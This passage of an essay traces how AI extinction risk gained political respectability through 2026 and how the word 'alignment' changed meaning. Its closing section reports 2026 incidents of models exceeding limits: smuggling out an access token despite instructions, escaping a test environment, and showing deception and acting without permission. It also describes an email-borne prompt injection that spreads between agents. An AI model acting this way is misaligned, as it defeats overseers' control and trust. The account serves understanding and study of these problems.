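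The organisers wrote that people found the worry hard to voice. They wanted to make this easier with a public list, which would create common knowledge of how many experts shared the worry. This could work even if the statement changed nobody's mind, because a professor who worries privately but assumes her colleagues don't has a reason to keep quiet until she sees their names.

Officials responded quickly. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament. In October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement but added that people need not lose sleep over the risk.

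This is the best evidence that a public statement can make a concern respectable, because GPT-4 was the leading public model both when Jean-Pierre laughed and when von der Leyen spoke. The comparison is imperfect because the two women worked for different governments, and politicians may have needed those months to take in what ChatGPT could do. The mechanism also seems to have differed somewhat from that of 2014, since the most important names this time were those of people who had built the technology.

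Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, agree that well-known scientists gave the concern "considerable legitimacy", but regret it. They think doomsday scenarios work like hype, winning attention through drama and urgency. In 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, they found many bold claims with little support. One paper describes AI developing motives once it becomes aware of "its own mortality", an idea Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on. Their review is a useful warning that a subject can enter academic journals without its arguments improving. It is less useful for judging Bostrom's own argument, because weak papers don't show that the strongest version of an argument is wrong.

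### From Bletchley to Paris

Sunak held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly through problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger spent six months helping to establish the British one. Ten years earlier, his colleagues had looked at him as if he were crazy for worrying about such risks.

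The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, who attended the summit, argued for a broader view of AI safety in a speech in London that week. She described a pensioner who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She meant to put present-day harms on the same level as extinction. The American government now included both in AI safety, which made it easier for supporters of one cause to support the other but gave opponents of either a reason to attack AI safety as a whole.

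The European Commission appointed Bengio in October 2024 to chair one of the groups writing its code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Bareis and colleagues. But the mood was already changing. At the Paris summit in February 2025, which the French hosts had named the AI Action Summit, the new American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration.

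Bareis and colleagues write that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. That is hard to reconcile with the Paris speech or with the political spending of Andreessen's firm. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, the firm was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and aimed to discourage AI regulation.

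### Why two institutes dropped the word "safety"

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would deal with serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also said the institute's work "won't change".

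If both statements were accurate, the government was mostly correcting an impression. Its institute had concentrated on severe risks from the start, under Ian Hogarth, who had co-authored the State of AI Report. It kept that concern after the name change, launching a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. But ministers evidently thought the word "safety" had become a liability because it now made people think of bias and censorship.

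The American government went further. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", according to the government technology site MeriTalk. He revoked Biden's order on AI the same week. In March, *Wired* reported that new instructions for the American institute's research partners dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations" for too long. In July, the administration issued an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which it lists on its *AI Action Plan* website.

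The March instructions are the clearest sign that grouping safety with fairness was politically damaging, because officials removed the terms together. The government remained concerned with "bias" but gave the word a different meaning, much as right-leaning newspapers had. The renamed centre was still responsible for testing whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, so the administration did not object to all safety work.

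But there were reasons besides the grouping. The January order also described existing policies as barriers to innovation, an objection that would have applied to concern about extinction even if nobody had ever linked it to fairness. California's bill on catastrophic risk had little to do with bias, and a Democratic governor vetoed it. The wish to stay on good terms with Washington was probably another cause of the British decision.

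### A task force on "Super Intelligence"

In July 2025 Brookings wrote that policymakers tended to dismiss existential risk as overblown and speculative. It approved of their skepticism, partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research as well as an ordinary human technician. Fifteen months later, Anthropic told investors that its models did a growing share of its research.

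By then the Trump administration had changed its approach. A June 2026 White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still promised not to stifle the industry but recognised "new national security considerations" in advanced AI. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that called for internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's answer to "the most alarming run" of AI safety failures yet. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start".

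Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force the following weekend. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and Vance is a member, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Less than two years earlier, Vance had told the Paris summit that he wasn't there to discuss safety.

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The group has 120 days, until February 2027, to work out how the government should respond. Its leaders warned companies to report incidents promptly and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But they discussed no new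 laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The name is poor evidence that the government accepts Bostrom's argument. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence". Bostrom's term for an intellect far beyond any human's now officially applies even to simple software, such as a program that sorts tax forms. "Model control" is more promising evidence, though it could refer to anything from controlling a machine that resists shutdown to setting rules about who may use a powerful model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) expects the group mostly to let the companies regulate themselves, with voluntary guidance from the government.

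The problems that officials and campaigners named beside the concern had changed a good deal over the decade:

| Document or body | Date | Neighbouring problems |
|---|---|---|
| White House report | October 2016 | Security, privacy and safety failures |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Pandemics, nuclear war |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, with bias and privacy elsewhere in the text |
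| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity |

The last row doesn't include bias or jobs. In the American government, the concern has become respectable as a national security issue rather than as one of several ethical issues.

### Did better AI do the work?

Coverage explains the early years best. AI improved between 2014 and 2016, but no system was close to escaping anyone's control, and the White House cited famous people's remarks as a reason for discussing the scenario. Without those remarks, officials would probably have said much less about superintelligence. But nine years of coverage on that scale brought the concern attention without making it respectable, as Jean-Pierre's laughter showed.

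The explanation that AI improved fits the change among researchers, which Krueger says began with GPT-3 and was well under way before ChatGPT. It also fits the events of autumn 2026. Hashim and Irwin attribute the troubles of Leading the Future mainly to the "rogue AI incidents" of the preceding months and the backlash against them. By October the fund had reported a quarter without new donations, groups that favour AI safety were spending heavily, and a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan was calling for a ban on superintelligent AI. Hashim and Irwin clearly welcome these developments, but the donation figures come from official filings.

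However, progress in AI alone can't explain why the British and American governments were less willing to use the word "safety" in 2025 than in 2023, because models had become considerably more capable. A change of government and the dispute over bias fit this shift much better, but they don't explain why the same president then created a task force, with no election in between and no change in his views on "woke" AI.

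The incidents of 2026 are also hard to separate from their coverage, because most officials and voters learned from the press that AI agents had broken into other people's computers. Reporters could now describe what some machines had already done, whereas the stories of 2014 had to quote a famous physicist on what machines might do one day.

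## What did readers come to think alignment means?

For Harvard Gazette's *One way of putting it* (2023), seven Harvard scholars each chose a word that summed up the year. Two picked "alignment", the only word chosen more than once. The psychologist Steven Pinker traced it to a fear that future AI systems will be "agents with goals of their own", one of which might eliminate cancer by exterminating humans. Isaac Kohane, who heads a department of biomedical informatics, compared alignment to teaching a very clever parrot not to embarrass you in front of your grandmother, and mentioned taking over the world only as something a chatbot might say.

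Pinker had noticed that "alignment" was ambiguous. He wrote that "in a milder form" the word was a synonym for AI safety, by which he meant problems such as bias and deepfakes.

By the mid-2020s, the definitions of alignment that readers could find differed considerably from what specialists had meant by the term in 2014. These definitions are only indirect evidence of what readers understood, but most people who look up a technical term have little else to rely on.

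### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

MIRI, the institute that Muehlhauser once led, used to call its goal "Friendly AI". According to a commenter on the linguistics blog Language Log (2025), the phrase caused confusion because MIRI's meaning was quite different from the ordinary one. MIRI's drafts still used it on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to the forum discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined?*. Someone from MIRI remembered getting the word from Stuart Russell, but when another participant later asked Russell at an event, he said he had not coined the name. MIRI chose "AI alignment" over "value alignment" so that nobody would think the whole problem was teaching a machine people's values.

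Another forum thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, traces the word "alignment" from a November 2014 essay by Russell to a research newsletter and a dedicated forum in 2018. Wikipedia's editors adopted it in April 2020 in place of "motivation control". A lecturer who taught the subject to undergraduates preferred "AI safety" because it was far clearer to newcomers. Another participant had seen specialists recommend "alignment" because "AI safety" had come to cover other ethical and security concerns. After some specialists switched, other people broadened the meaning of "alignment" too.

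In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the AI's motives rather than its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them, when the employer really prefers oranges, is still aligned because it was trying to do what the employer wanted. Christiano also left out the problem of working out what is right, which he thought was less urgent and expected to need different methods.

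He admitted that a broader definition would be defensible and that his own was "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody knows quite what it means for a machine to try to do something. He pointed out that evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but that it would be wrong to say people have an incentive to reproduce as much as possible.

By this standard, a chatbot that gets a date wrong because it lacks the information isn't misaligned, and one that helps a bigot write propaganda as intended is aligned with the bigot. Most later definitions for general readers imply the opposite in at least one of these cases.

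### Bias and extinction in one story

*The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) took the word "alignment" to a much wider audience. According to the book's description, "ethical and potentially existential risks emerge" when machines that learn from data don't do what people want, and researchers call this the alignment problem. The first examples are programs that pick up gender bias while sorting job applications, and algorithms that seem to assess Black and white defendants differently. A set of reading notes, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, quotes Christian as wanting models to "capture our norms and values", understand what people mean and "above all, do what we want". His aim includes both values and obedience, although they can conflict.

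Christian connected the two subjects deliberately. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *#92*), he recalled starting with a hunch that fairness and technical safety were "really part of the same project". The people he talked to were split about evenly. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, agreed with him early on and told him that the problems were closely related even at a technical level.

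The best case for the broad meaning is that a parole formula with six parameters and a language model with 100 billion can both learn a poor stand-in for what people want. An employer who wants good staff gives a program the records of past hires, who were mostly men, and it learns to prefer men. Wiener's factory owner wanted profit but asked for bottles. Both machines did well by the measure they were given but didn't produce what their users wanted. Better ways of finding out what people mean, or of seeing what a model has learned, should help with both problems. Biased programs already exist, so researchers can test their methods on them. Christian thought the field could perhaps stop using Bostrom's paperclip machine as an example, now that it had "real catastrophes to point to".

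Christian also put bias first to persuade readers. The first third of the book is about racial bias, hiring and medical errors, which he called "an on-ramp" for people who had never thought seriously about AI safety. Someone who accepts that a person can go to jail because a program learned from the wrong data can then imagine worse failures of the same kind. Most trend lists put bias and extinction near each other without connecting them. Christian connected them by making bias the first step of his argument rather than a topic competing for space.

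The plan depends on people reading to the end. Wiblin skipped the first third of the book in his interview because his listeners could regularly read about those topics in the news. A reader who stopped after that third could reasonably conclude that alignment means fixing biased software. The comparison also doesn't cover the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves better when it detects a test. A biased hiring program doesn't do this, so a cure for its bias might not help with a system that does.

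### How the word acquired customers

In January 2022, OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-3, the language model it sold to businesses. In *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, Kahn (2022) told *Fortune* readers that alignment meant making sure an AI system "does what humans want it to do". He wrote that alignment gets harder as systems become more capable, and that OpenAI cared about it because the company hoped to build artificial general intelligence. He added that GPT-3, the only product OpenAI sold, already had an alignment problem.

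GPT-3 was awkward to use. If a customer told it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well reply with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. It had learned from books and the internet how text tends to continue, and a request like that could easily be part of a list. It also made things up and wrote sexist, racist and Islamophobic text. Kahn called all of these alignment problems.

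OpenAI's remedy was the training on human feedback that Benaich and Hogarth described later that year. The model first learned to imitate tens of thousands of replies that people had written to prompts like those customers sent, and then trained on the feedback. The new model, InstructGPT, did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic tests, but reviewers and trial customers much preferred it, and OpenAI made it the default for all its customers.

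"Better aligned" could now describe an improvement that a business would notice and pay for. The research and the product had always been closely connected. Christiano, one of the main developers of training on human feedback, led OpenAI's language model alignment team before he left to found a research institute.

### What people found when they looked it up

After ChatGPT came out, newspapers and websites published AI glossaries for confused readers. TIME's *The A to Z of Artificial Intelligence*, from the months after GPT-4's release, kept the original meaning of alignment. It called alignment "one of the most profound long-term safety challenges in AI" and described future machines that might harm humanity while pursuing arbitrary goals, or deliberately seek power. It covered bias and false answers in separate entries, and discussed Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been hostile to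 its users, under "competitive pressure".

Quanta Magazine had illustrated the same meaning with a household example in December 2022. A programmer rewarded his robot vacuum cleaner for speed and punished it whenever its front bumper hit something, so it always drove backwards. The magazine explained that alignment researchers saw an existential risk in this kind of failure to understand what people really want.

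CNET's *ChatGPT Glossary* defines alignment as "tweaking an AI to better produce the desired outcome", which might mean anything from moderating content to keeping conversations positive. The glossary mentions a superintelligence that could turn hostile, but under "AI safety". The Conversation's *AI to Z* illustrates the alignment problem with Google Photos' racist tagging of pictures. A TIME reader and a CNET reader could agree that alignment was important but mean different things by it.

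Companies explain alignment with their customers in mind. Jonker and Gomstyn (2024) wrote *What is AI alignment?* for IBM, which advertises its AI governance software on the same page. They define alignment as encoding human values and goals into models to make them "as helpful, safe and reliable as possible". Their first example is a chatbot asked how to build a weapon. They list four risks of misalignment, beginning with bias and ending with extinction, which they introduce with the words "As far-fetched as it might sound". They explain that risk fairly, using Bostrom's paperclip example. But they also recommend corporate ethics boards as a way to achieve alignment, although a board can do little about a system that resists being switched off.

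Another IBM explainer, Jonker and McGrath's *What is superalignment?*, uses a separate term for the control of superintelligent systems. Alignment today, they write, is largely about making models helpful, safe and reliable. ITPro's *What is AI alignment?* presents alignment to businesses as important for keeping AI agents from exposing them to risks.

The change is easiest to see at the World Economic Forum, which kept using the same phrase. In the Forum's 2017 risk report, Russell used "value alignment" for the King Midas problem, which can arise in any culture. The Forum's October 2024 white paper, *AI Value Alignment*, describes its subject as aligning AI with "societal values such as fairness, privacy and justice" (World Economic Forum, 2024). It advises developers to tailor their systems to local culture and law because these values differ between regions.

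The American defence department's AI office, CDAO, cites Christian's book in its lexicon but describes the alignment problem as a mismatch with people's "moral or aesthetic preferences". Under that definition, a machine could be misaligned because its aesthetic preferences differ from people's.

Some reference pages stay closer to the older meaning. TechTarget's *AI alignment* mentions existential risk and machines that might develop their own goals. Stanford HAI's *What is AI Alignment?* defines it as making a system's goals and behaviour match people's "values, rules, and intentions", even in new situations. The CoinRun agents failed to meet that last condition when researchers moved the coin.

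These definitions show that by 2023 several meanings of alignment were in use at once, and that writers usually didn't tell readers that there were others. The definitions are too few, and too many are undated, to show a steady shift from one meaning to another. TIME's glossary and Kohane's parrot probably appeared within a year of each other.

### One reply, four verdicts

The definitions fall into roughly four groups, which would judge GPT-3's useless reply about the moon landing very differently.

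| What "aligned" means | Example of this use | Verdict on GPT-3's reply |
|---|---|---|
| People can control a system more capable than they are | TIME | No danger, since GPT-3 could not resist anyone, but a small sign that training can produce an aim nobody chose |
| The system does what its user asks | Kahn | A plain failure |
| The system conforms to human values, including fairness | World Economic Forum | No failure, because the reply wrongs nobody |
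| The company keeps harmful or unpleasant output out of its product | *ChatGPT Glossary* | No failure, because the reply contains nothing to remove |

Christiano thought it was hard to talk about alignment at all when a system is too weak to understand its operator.

A change can make a model more aligned in one sense and less aligned in another. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, told Kahn that InstructGPT followed instructions so well that someone could easily teach it to be more racist or sexist. That is progress if alignment means obedience, but not if it means fairness. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a weapon acts in line with human values by disobeying its user. A company can therefore truthfully announce that its new model is better aligned without telling customers what has improved. A model could also be obedient, fair and polite in every test without anyone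 knowing whether people could stop it if it resisted.

### An empty signifier

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, think the vagueness of "alignment" is part of its appeal. They borrow the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for a word that different groups can rally round because it has no fixed meaning. They list researchers who had used "alignment" to mean matching people's standards, wants, motives, preferences, intentions or goals, and others who used it to mean preventing suffering or even extinction. Hardly anyone objects to aligned AI in principle, so people can support it without agreeing on what it means.

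That stops working when a company trains a model, because someone has to write instructions for the people who rate its answers. Kirk and colleagues describe two choices. The first is whether to ask raters which answer is better or to ask about particular qualities, such as honesty and harmlessness. The second is whether to define those terms in detail or let each rater decide what they mean.

When ten raters disagree about whether a joke is harmful, a company with a detailed rulebook will treat the minority as mistaken, while one that wants a range of opinions will keep the disagreement as useful data. Deciding which values to teach a model therefore means deciding whose values count. In one project, the developers based their definition of safety on Google's AI principles. A reader who hears that such a model follows "human values" may not realise that one company wrote them.

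This criticism is strongest against definitions based on human values and weaker against the original concern, because people with very different values would all want to be able to stop a machine that was harming them, even if they disagreed about who should have that power.

The online post *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes replacing "alignment" with two words. "Aimability" means that an AI does what its owner intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" means choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. According to the post, almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability. If that is right, people who learn the word "alignment" from the Forum or the defence department hear mostly about goalcraft, which few technical researchers work on.

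### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Some people who feared extinction responded with a joking substitute for "alignment". In March 2023, MIRI (2023) published a post about a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the established term in brackets. The ugly new word is useful because companies are unlikely to advertise chatbots with it, and readers could not take it to mean good manners.

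People who use the word "alignment" disagree about whether it had a clear meaning that others later corrupted. According to the newsletter post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the word was invented to refer to the hard technical problem of existential safety. A commenter on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* rejected the idea that outsiders had corrupted a clear term, and blamed the community itself for defining its terms badly and hiding "complicated empirical claims" in them.

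The history partly supports both. The first MIRI paper to use the term was called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, so there is little doubt that it originally referred to superintelligence. But Christiano's definition, an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, does not mention extinction and could describe a helpful chatbot as easily as a safe superintelligence. Kahn was not misusing the word when he applied it to GPT-3, and Leike, a specialist, used it in much the same way.

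"Notkilleveryoneism" avoids that problem by naming the disaster, but anyone who uses the term appears to predict that AI would kill everyone. Some people who worry about losing control of AI expect a less complete disaster.

### Misalignment in the news

In late September 2026, OpenAI published nine "misalignment reports" about its own models. The newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) called them "misalignment incidents" and described several. In May, an internal model smuggled out a private access token to look at another team's work on a mathematical problem, although OpenAI had twice told it to work entirely locally. On 20 September, another model escaped from its closed test environment and reached an outside chatbot. Monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run in under three hours.

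Alignment was also a selling point that month. Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40 percent less to run than Opus 5 and tried to get around its limits 85 percent less often on the company's most comprehensive alignment test. A week later OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol but held back the larger GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests. Last Week in AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that testers had found more deception in Astra and a tendency to act without asking permission.

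In this coverage, misalignment means incidents that staff can date, count and rank by severity, with little mention of a distant catastrophe. These incidents also differ from the rudeness and unfairness described in the chatbot glossaries. A model that ignores the same instruction twice has pursued a task past a limit that people set. This use of the word moves back towards its original meaning and is much closer to what worried Wiener and Omohundro, although it doesn't involve superintelligence and people could still stop the model.

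One of the nine reports is a less clear example of misalignment. OpenAI showed, with a weak model under controlled conditions, that an email could instruct any AI agent that read it to reply in Spanish and paste the whole email into the reply, which would pass the instructions on. Most people would call it a security flaw when an agent obeys the wrong person like this, and by Christiano's definition it might be an honest mistake rather than misalignment.

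Many newspaper readers may not have noticed the word "alignment". Last Week in AI lists nine news stories on these events, from TechCrunch, *Wired*, *The New York Times* and The Verge. Two of the headlines contain "rogue", two contain "hack" and two are about safety, but none contains "alignment" or "misalignment". The articles themselves may well use the word. Anyone who only skimmed the headlines read that AI agents had gone rogue, a term that suggests the malice Muehlhauser had tried to rule out in 2014.

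A few examples suggest how lay people understand the word. Nerlich knew it only from car tyres in 2023, and in July 2025 one Language Log commenter explained to another that garages align the wheels, not the tyres. People who write about language for pleasure are not typical, though. A survey could show a broader group GPT-3's reply about the moon landing, a hiring program that prefers men and the model with the smuggled token, and ask which is a failure of alignment.
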